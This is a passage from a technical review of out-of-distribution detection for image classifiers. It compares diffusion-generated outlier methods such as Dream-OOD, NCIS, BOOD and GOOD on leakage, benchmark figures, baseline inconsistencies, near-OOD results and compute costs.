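SBOG measures rarity with an energy of its own, unrelated to the classifier's energy score. For a vector $v$ and training vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

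$$E(v) = -\varepsilon \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(v, z_i)/\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ controls how quickly the influence of a training vector fades. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a vector at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 from three training vectors has an energy of 0.22. One at distances 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has an energy of 0.68, so it has less support from the data. Unlike k-NN distance, this measure uses all the training vectors, with the near ones counting most.

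The search works like Dream-OOD's, with this energy in place of k-NN distance and two added conditions. A candidate's energy must exceed one threshold, and its cosine similarity to the class-name embedding must exceed another. SBOG decodes the highest-energy candidate that meets both.

Sun and Liu compared the 250 best candidates with and without the similarity requirement:

| Measure | Without the requirement | With it |
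|---|---|---|
| Intended-class purity | 0.381 | 0.824 |
| Similarity to the class name | 0.329 | 0.602 |
| Margin over other classes | −0.074 | 0.220 |

The first column shows a problem for methods that search only for rare vectors. Most of the candidates did not stay with their source class, and the negative margin suggests that a typical candidate was closer to another known class. An image decoded faithfully from that candidate would show the other class.

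The requirement prevents this drift but could bring back the original problem, since a vector that closely matches "hen" may well decode into a hen. Sun and Liu call their outliers "class-consistent", an odd goal for images that are supposed to belong to no known class. Still, SBOG does almost as well as BOOD on CIFAR-100, so leakage has not ruined the detector. Its vectors may decode into strange objects that only resemble the class. The three measures can't confirm this because they measure vectors, not images.

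The theory behind SBOG does not guarantee that its outliers lie outside the known classes either. Sun and Liu prove that with enough data, and under some conditions on the margins, their sampler behaves as if it knew the true distribution of ID vectors. They note that this result concerns agreement with their own energy criterion, not with an independently defined boundary.

### Counting the leaks

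Ilyas and colleagues come closest to measuring leakage. They counted 1,307 cases where the replacement for a car was also a car, which works out to a leakage rate of 13% before filtering. SynOE-OD doesn't retry after restoring an original image, so it produces 11% fewer outliers than attempts.

Restoring the originals raised average precision for cars by 3.7 points, a large effect for so few wrong labels. The training set has 38,100 cars with the originals restored, and without this step about one in 29 would carry the outlier label. Some of the gain may come from having 3.6% more correctly labelled cars, but that increase is unlikely to explain all of it.

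The number of pictures a filter discards does not measure how many leaks remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show a known class, and a filter catches 80 of them but also discards 45 good outliers. It removes 125 pictures, and 20 of the remaining 875, or 2.3%, still show a known class. Measuring that rate requires a separate check of the remaining pictures. Ilyas and colleagues reviewed the corrected labels by hand for a subset of the data but give no error rate.

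There is no comparable count for the image classifiers. Du and colleagues and Liao and colleagues show example pictures, and Gao and colleagues rely on the energy that their own guidance raises. People could make a basic measurement with little work by labelling 500 randomly chosen outliers. If they found a known class in 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points.

Agreeing on the labels would be harder. Some published examples are borderline, such as NCIS's clay hamster, GOOD's cartoon mice and RODEO's broken screws. Labellers would need to be told whether a known object in an unfamiliar form counts as known, and a useful study would report the doubtful cases separately.

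### Bad-OOD: keeping outliers of middling confidence

*Bad-OOD*, a paper on the ICLR machine-learning conference's website, treats leakage and remoteness as two ends of one scale and selects outliers from the middle. The method starts with a pretrained representation diffusion model, which generates embeddings that summarise a whole image. This model needs no class labels or text, so the starting point doesn't depend on a class name.

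A binary classifier then learns to separate ID data from the generated outliers, and its confidence determines which outliers to use. A candidate with a 3% chance of being an outlier probably looks like ID data. One with a 99% chance is easy to recognise and adds little to training. A candidate at 60% differs from the ID data but is still hard to separate from it. *Bad-OOD* finds that these mid-confidence outliers are the most informative and using them significantly improves detection. Its abstract gives no figures for the improvement.

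For this to work, the classifier has to be calibrated, so that about 60% of the candidates it rates 60% likely to be outliers really are. Neural networks are often overconfident and give almost every input a probability near 0 or 1, which leaves few candidates in the middle. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logit by a constant. Dividing a logit of 4 by 4, for example, lowers the probability from 98% to 73%. Temperature scaling changes which candidates fall inside a fixed middle band without changing their ranking.

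The classifier is trained on the same generated outliers that it has to filter, and some of those may be leaks. If a share $\lambda$ of them is indistinguishable from ID data, and ID data and generated outliers have equal weight in training, a perfectly calibrated classifier gives each leaked example an outlier probability of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At 10% leakage this is 9%, low enough for the example to be discarded. At 50% it is 33%, which could fall in the middle band. Filtering by confidence should therefore work best when leakage is already modest.

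The classifier could also separate real from generated examples by traces of the generation process, much as the NCIS detectors used traces of resizing. It could then confidently label a generated image as an outlier even if the image still showed a hen, so its confidence would be little evidence of what the image shows. A second model trained on other data, like the one in SynOE-OD, is less prone to both problems.

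Collections of real images need similar sorting when they contain unlabelled ID images along with the outliers. Earlier methods used clustering to divide such a collection into ID and OOD. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a third group so that not every image is forced into ID or OOD, which makes the assignments to those two groups more reliable. *Bad-OOD* instead deliberately trains on the uncertain images between ID and OOD, where outliers are most informative but wrong labels are also harder to spot.

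## Measured gains and costs compared

Most of the papers on image classifiers use the same two ID datasets and similar OOD test sets, so their detection results fit into one table. The table is not a strict ranking, because differences in test conditions sometimes affect the results more than the outliers do.

### The published averages

All figures are percentages averaged over the usual far-OOD test sets. The first six rows are ordinary classifiers trained without outliers, and they differ only in their test-time score. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from each class's average, and ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are. "GAN" is the 2018 method by Kimin Lee and others.

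| Method | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 48.08 | 90.01 | 80.15 | 76.45 |
| Energy | 48.68 | 89.46 | 80.19 | 77.07 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.55 | 72.42 | 68.45 | 80.92 |
| k-NN distance | 41.38 | 91.20 | 74.25 | 79.51 |
| ViM | 67.03 | 86.61 | 67.98 | 82.81 |
| ReAct | 41.17 | 91.64 | 77.46 | 78.86 |
| GAN | 85.42 | 66.98 | 87.36 | 69.21 |
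| VOS | 49.02 | 90.03 | 73.98 | 79.48 |
| NPOS | 44.00 | 89.04 | 46.68 | 85.90 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.76 | 92.02 | 40.31 | 90.15 |
| NCIS | 33.89 | 93.32 | 10.84 | 97.48 |
| BOOD | 35.37 | 92.44 | 10.67 | 97.42 |
| FodFoM | – | – | 34.45 | 93.52 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.82 | 92.81 | – | – |
| GOOD, unified score | 17.68 | 96.30 | 19.50 | 94.68 |

Du and colleagues published the results in every row down to Dream-OOD. The NCIS, BOOD and GOOD rows come from the papers that introduced those systems, and the FodFoM row comes from the CIFAR-100 comparison by Gao and colleagues.

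On ImageNet-100, ReAct does better than VOS and NPOS on both measures without training on outliers. NCIS has an FPR95 7.3 points lower than ReAct's. The gains are far larger on CIFAR-100, where the best ordinary classifier in the table accepts 68% of the OOD images and NCIS and BOOD accept about 11%. Detection with the GAN is worse than with the ordinary energy score on both datasets, so training on generated images does not always help.

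### Copied figures and a moving baseline

Later papers report identical figures for ordinary classifiers, VOS and NPOS. Doorenbos and colleagues state that they took their baselines from the Dream-OOD experiments. Reusing results saves computation, but any peculiarity of the original runs affects every comparison that reuses them.

On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues' ordinary classifier has an FPR95 of about 80% with softmax or energy, while Gao and colleagues report 48.31% for a classifier trained without outliers. This 32-point difference between baselines is larger than the difference between Dream-OOD and BOOD. GOOD's FPR95 of 19.50% is 60% below its own baseline, while those of NCIS and BOOD are about 87% below the copied energy baseline. Nobody knows how the three methods would compare from the same baseline.

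The 48.31% baseline also has problems. Gao and colleagues give an AUROC of 84.38% for both house numbers and Places365, but their printed average of 84.21% is correct only if one of these figures is 77.79%. They also put Dream-OOD's figure for "LSUN" in the column for LSUN-R, a resized version of the LSUN scenes. If the two papers used different versions, the comparison on that set is invalid.

Training settings vary as well:

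| Setting | Dream-OOD | NCIS | BOOD | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs, ImageNet-100 | 100 | 20 | – | 50, after ordinary training |
| Epochs, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 250 | – | 200, after ordinary training |
| Initial learning rate, ImageNet-100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Initial learning rate, CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Loss weight, ImageNet-100 / CIFAR-100 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
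| Number of outliers | 100,000 | – | 100,000 | 23,000 |

Doorenbos and colleagues reused Dream-OOD's code, but the two papers give different numbers of epochs, perhaps because the Dream-OOD code does not exactly match its paper.

GOOD's best results also depend on its unified score. With the energy score instead, its FPR95 on ImageNet-100 is only about 3 points lower than NCIS's.

A partial rerun by another group shows how much the test conditions matter. Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, present a method called Outlier-Aware Learning and compare it with VOS and NPOS. They ran both older methods in code built mainly on the OpenOOD benchmark, with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Three of their test sets also appear in the Dream-OOD table:

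| Method | Test set | FPR95, Dream-OOD paper | FPR95, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | SVHN | 84.90 | 38.50 |
| Energy | Places365 | 82.05 | 44.62 |
| Energy | Textures | 78.70 | 86.09 |
| VOS | SVHN | 78.50 | 47.51 |
| VOS | Places365 | 84.55 | 46.66 |
| VOS | Textures | 75.35 | 88.32 |
| NPOS | SVHN | 11.14 | 89.04 |
| NPOS | Places365 | 79.08 | 94.30 |
| NPOS | Textures | 35.20 | 90.26 |

The ordinary classifier improves by 46 points on house numbers and 37 on Places365, with the same scoring method. VOS no longer beats it on any of the three sets. NPOS falls from the best of the three methods on every set to the worst. Its average AUROC over six test sets is 52%, barely above guessing, so its training probably failed in this setup. The result is therefore weak evidence of how good NPOS is when it works, but it shows that a published result may not hold when the code and image size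 change.

The same paper also shows how comparing against figures copied from another paper can exaggerate a gain. On Places365, Outlier-Aware Learning has an FPR95 of 41.14%, and Gao, He and Pu report a lead of almost 30 points over Dream-OOD's published 70.85%. But their ordinary classifier was at 44.62%, so their method improved on it by only 3.5 points. On house numbers, their method beats Dream-OOD's published figure by 16 points but is 4 points worse than their ordinary classifier.

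### What the averages hide

The four far-OOD sets for ImageNet-100 contain plants, two kinds of scenes, and textures. Separating the textures from the rest changes the order of several methods:

| Method | FPR95 on Textures | Average FPR95 on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 63.80 | 43.63 |
| k-NN distance | 12.92 | 50.86 |
| ViM | 15.60 | 84.17 |
| ReAct | 59.30 | 35.13 |
| VOS | 66.10 | 43.33 |
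| NPOS | 8.98 | 55.68 |
| Dream-OOD | 53.99 | 33.62 |
| NCIS | 44.83 | 30.24 |
| BOOD | 51.88 | 29.86 |
| GOOD, unified score | 19.51 | 17.07 |

NPOS has a better overall average than the energy score only because of its results on Textures. It is 12 points worse on plants and scenes. Dream-OOD accepts six times as many textures as NPOS but far fewer of the other images. Without Textures, BOOD moves slightly ahead of NCIS, and Dream-OOD leads ReAct by only 1.5 points.

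The right choice therefore depends on whether a user expects unfamiliar objects and scenes, or close-up surfaces and sensor faults that look like textures. An equal average over the four sets is representative only if a quarter of unfamiliar inputs are textures, which would be true of few applications.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. On Places, Dream-OOD's 39.87% is 5.2 points better than the best baseline in Du and colleagues' table, ReAct at 45.10%, and VOS reaches 47.60%. The paper instead describes the result as an improvement of 19.79 points over "the best baseline NPOS".

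Three of the five CIFAR-100 test sets consist of scenes, so scenes make up 60% of the average. Dream-OOD's results vary widely across those three sets, from wrongly accepting 1% of the iSUN images to 71% of Places365. FodFoM varies much less, from 28% on LSUN to 42% on Places365. It does better than Dream-OOD on house numbers, Places365 and Textures, and worse on LSUN and iSUN.

BOOD and NCIS differ mainly in their worst cases, which are 41% on Places365 for BOOD and 22% on LSUN for NCIS, so a user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect might reasonably prefer NCIS.

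### Near-OOD images

Liao and colleagues tested BOOD and Dream-OOD on NINCO and SSB-hard, with ImageNet-100 as the ID data:

| Test set | Dream-OOD FPR95 | BOOD FPR95 | Dream-OOD AUROC | BOOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 57.08 | 54.37 | 89.51 | 89.82 |
| SSB-hard | 77.29 | 75.48 | 74.77 | 80.82 |
| **Average** | 67.19 | 64.93 | 82.14 | 85.32 |

Both detectors accept about two thirds of the near-OOD images, compared with 35% to 39% of the far-OOD images. BOOD's average lead of 3.2 points of AUROC comes almost entirely from SSB-hard, since the two systems are 0.3 points apart on NINCO. BOOD ranks the SSB-hard images better overall, with an AUROC 6 points higher, but its FPR95 is less than 2 points lower, and it still accepts three quarters of these images at the usual threshold.

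The comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier, so it can't show whether either system improves near-OOD detection. An improvement isn't certain, because training on Dream-OOD's images lowered near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200.

The test is probably also easier than the same test on the full ImageNet-1K. The makers of SSB-hard chose classes that resemble some of ImageNet's 1,000, and many of those 1,000 are missing from ImageNet-100. An unfamiliar breed of dog, for example, is less likely to closely resemble one of 100 known classes than one of 1,000.

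Near-OOD results for the other systems come from different ID data. Yoon and colleagues report that SONA beat its baselines by about 6 points of AUROC, but their ImageNet-200 comparison did not include BOOD or NCIS. NCIS beat Dream-OOD in all four of Karzanov and Detyniecki's near-OOD problems, which used ID data such as digits and retinal images.

### Generated outliers and real ones

Generated outliers are meant to replace collections of real images, so the most direct test is to train the same classifier on each. Du and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images, a collection of 300,000 photographs that excludes the CIFAR-100 classes:

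| Training outliers | Number | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 300,000 | 54.32 | 91.34 |
| Dream-OOD | 100,000 | 40.31 | 90.15 |

Dream-OOD has a much better FPR95 and a slightly worse AUROC. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 counts how many OOD images pass one threshold, while AUROC also depends on how high they score relative to ID images. As a simplified example, suppose every OOD image that a detector rejects scores below all ID images. If 40% of the OOD images pass the threshold and each outscores a quarter of the ID images, AUROC is $1 - 0.40 \times 0.25 = 90\%$. If 54% pass but each outscores only 16% of the ID images, AUROC is higher despite the worse FPR95, at $1 - 0.54 \times 0.16 = 91\%$.

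Dream-OOD's detector is better at the usual threshold. A user willing to reject more ID images might do better with the detector trained on real outliers, because a stricter threshold would catch many of the OOD images that it narrowly accepts at the usual one.

The result covers one dataset and one training configuration, which Du and colleagues used for both kinds of outliers. Using the same configuration makes the comparison simple but may favour the kind they chose the settings for. The published figures for NCIS and BOOD are better than those for the real outliers on both measures, but neither paper includes a new run with real images.

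Real outliers are also a better option when a suitable collection already exists, since they require no image generation. None of these papers measures how many hours it takes to assemble and clean such a collection.

### The case against decoding to pixels

Outlier-Aware Learning uses Stable Diffusion without producing finished images. Gao, He and Pu argue that outliers in high-dimensional pixel space make training harder, and that outlier training can reduce accuracy on the known classes.

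The published accuracy figures do not support a general objection to pixels. The next table gives the change from an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy is 87.64% on ImageNet-100 and 79.04% on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Form of the outliers | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | Feature vectors | −0.14 | −0.48 |
| NPOS | Feature vectors | −2.27 | −0.81 |
| GAN | Images | −8.12 | −8.92 |
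| Dream-OOD | Images | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| NCIS | Images | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| BOOD | Images | +0.28 | −1.01 |
| GOOD | Images | −0.48 | – |

The GAN causes a large drop, but Dream-OOD loses only 0.1 points on each dataset, less than VOS or NPOS. In Gao, He and Pu's own experiments, the clearest drop is from 76.22% to 74.04% with VOS, which generates feature vectors rather than images.

Their alternative works in five steps:

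1. A vision transformer already trained on the ID data computes features for the training images.
2. A k-NN search finds isolated features, adds Gaussian noise and keeps the most distant results, much as in Dream-OOD.
3. These vectors replace the class name in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates 300 latents. The software doesn't decode them.
4. The software averages each latent over its channels and rows. For a 512-pixel image, this turns 4 × 64 × 64 numbers into 64.
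5. A smaller ResNet-18 learns to classify the ID images. Extra loss terms reduce the mutual information between its features and both kinds of outliers, the noisy features and the averaged latents.

The transformer is also the teacher in knowledge distillation, in which the ResNet learns to match the transformer's predictions and features on ID images as well as the correct labels.

Step 4 discards almost all of a latent's information about shape and layout. The ResNet also never processes the outlier vectors, which pass only through small layers that bring them to the right length. As with VOS, the classifier's early layers therefore can't learn what an unfamiliar image looks like.

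The vectors in step 3 also may not be meaningful inputs to Stable Diffusion. Dream-OOD trains its encoder to place images near the embeddings of their class names, but Outlier-Aware Learning takes its vectors from a transformer without this training and only adjusts their length.

Gao, He and Pu use mutual-information terms to increase the distance between ID and OOD features, but mutual information measures dependence, not distance. If training pairs each ID image with an outlier drawn at random, the two are already independent, even if their features overlap completely. A similar term makes more sense in SONA, because each of its outliers is an edited version of a particular photograph.

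On CIFAR-100, Outlier-Aware Learning lowers average FPR95 over six test sets from 55.83% to 51.30%, compared with an ordinary classifier using the energy score. On CIFAR-10, it lowers FPR95 from 23.22% to 17.89%. An ablation on CIFAR-100 shows where the improvement comes from:

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.83 | 80.85 | 76.22 |
| Outlier terms only | 55.93 | 80.12 | 75.06 |
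| Distillation only | 51.45 | 83.50 | 77.42 |
| Distillation and noisy features | 48.72 | 84.41 | 77.66 |
| Full method, best of three runs | 47.00 | 84.91 | 76.76 |
| Full method, average of three runs | 51.30 | 83.36 | 76.89 |

Distillation alone does as well as the average full run and gives better accuracy. Without a teacher, the outlier terms slightly worsen all three measures. Gao, He and Pu compare the fourth row with the best full run and credit the diffusion outliers for the improvement, but the average full run is 2.6 points worse than the fourth row in FPR95. The full method's FPR95 also varies by about 4 points between runs, so this experiment gives no clear evidence that the diffusion outliers help.

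The teacher's influence is even clearer with a larger student network. Training a ResNet-50 with the full method raises its accuracy on known classes from 75.16% to 86.37% and lowers its FPR95 from 59.55% to 40.08%. The outliers are unlikely to have caused the 11-point gain in accuracy.

The method improves detection with the energy score and with GEN, another score computed from the classifier's outputs, but average FPR95 gets slightly worse with the largest softmax probability or k-NN distance. The ordinary classifier with k-NN distance has an AUROC of 83.67%, higher than the full method with energy.

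Near-OOD results are also mixed. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet falls from 58.47% to 54.25%, but it varies by more than 8 points between runs. On CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 rises from 60.84% to 61.24%.

Outliers in latent form could still be useful. A fairer test would train the same classifier once on full latents and once on the images decoded from them, without a teacher either time.

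### Running times

Three groups published times for the stages of their pipelines, in hours. "Preparation" means training an encoder and choosing the vectors.

| Timed by | Method | Preparation | Generation | Classifier training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Ordinary classifier | – | – | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Du and colleagues | VOS | – | – | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Du and colleagues | NPOS | – | – | 8.4 | 8.4 |
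| Du and colleagues | GAN | – | – | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Du and colleagues | Dream-OOD | 8.2 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Liao and colleagues | Dream-OOD | 0.66 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
| Liao and colleagues | BOOD | 0.72 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
| Gao, He and Pu | Ordinary classifier | – | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gao, He and Pu | VOS | – | – | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Gao, He and Pu | Outlier-Aware Learning | – | 0.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 |

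Du and colleagues found that on ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD takes 3.3 times as long as an ordinary classifier and VOS adds no measurable time. Gao, He and Pu found that on CIFAR-100, VOS takes more than five times as long as an ordinary classifier. These ratios depend on the code and settings.

BOOD and Dream-OOD take about the same time when the same group times both. BOOD's boundary search takes about 0.1 hours and Dream-OOD's sampling takes 0.05, a small difference next to 7.5 hours of image generation. The two timings of Dream-OOD's preparation differ more. One is 8.2 hours, as long as a full classifier training run, and the other is 0.66 hours, a small fraction of one. Liao and colleagues may have timed the small CIFAR-100 images, which could explain the gap, but they don't name the dataset in their timing table.

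Du and colleagues generated 100,000 images in 10.1 hours, or 0.36 seconds per image. They name their graphics processor, the RTX 2080 Ti, but don't say how many they used, so the total in GPU-hours is unknown. A 10-hour job on eight processors, for example, uses 80 GPU-hours. Outlier-Aware Learning needed half an hour for 300 latents on a single V100, or 6 seconds each, though that may include some setup time. At that rate, 100,000 images would take 167 GPU-hours. Du and colleagues therefore probably ran many processors in parallel, and generation may have taken far more than 10 GPU-hours.

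NCIS is the other system with a known processor count. Its embedding stage on CIFAR-100 took 13 hours on eight A100 processors, or 104 GPU-hours, before it generated any outliers. Each embedding takes 96 noise predictions, and the gradient passes back through all of them. Sampling one outlier in 50 steps takes about 100 predictions with classifier-free guidance but needs no gradients. At the same rate per image, embedding the roughly 130,000 images of ImageNet-100 would take about 270 GPU-hours.

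Embedding only a fraction of the training images would take proportionally less time. Doorenbos and colleagues report that training the volume-preserving network adds only 30 to 40 minutes on one RTX 3090.

GOOD needs no encoder and only 23,000 images, but each takes 5.7 times as long to generate as an unconditional image. Generating them therefore takes as long as generating 131,000 unconditional images, 31% more than Dream-OOD's 100,000. At Dream-OOD's rate, that would take about 13 hours. Adding 8.2 hours for the initial classifier and about 4 for 50 epochs of fine-tuning gives roughly 26 hours, close to Dream-OOD's total. This agrees with Gao and colleagues, who describe the overall computation as comparable or lower. The estimate may be too high, because unconditional sampling can need half as many noise predictions as Dream-OOD's guided sampling.

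Generating fewer outliers is the easiest way to reduce compute. Doorenbos and colleagues found that FPR95 falls as a power law in the number of outliers, so each further improvement takes more images than the last. With 6,400 outliers, NCIS reached an FPR95 of 12.8% on CIFAR-100, only 2 percentage points worse than in its main experiment. A few thousand images may therefore be enough when compute is limited.

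### Storage and the cost of use

Liao and colleagues also compared storage on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Feature vectors | Images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 2.9 GB | 11.67 GB | 14.57 GB |
| BOOD | 7.32 MB | 11.7 GB | 11.7 GB |

BOOD's 7.32 MB is the space needed for 2,500 vectors of 768 numbers at four bytes each, which matches the 5% of training features that it keeps. Dream-OOD's 2.9 GB would hold about a million such vectors, or ten for every image it decodes. The difference matters little in practice, because the images take up most of the space and either method's total fits on an ordinary disk.

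All of these requirements apply only during training. Once the classifier is in use, Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD add only the small network that turns energy into a score. GOOD's unified score also requires storing the training features and searching them for neighbours of each test image.
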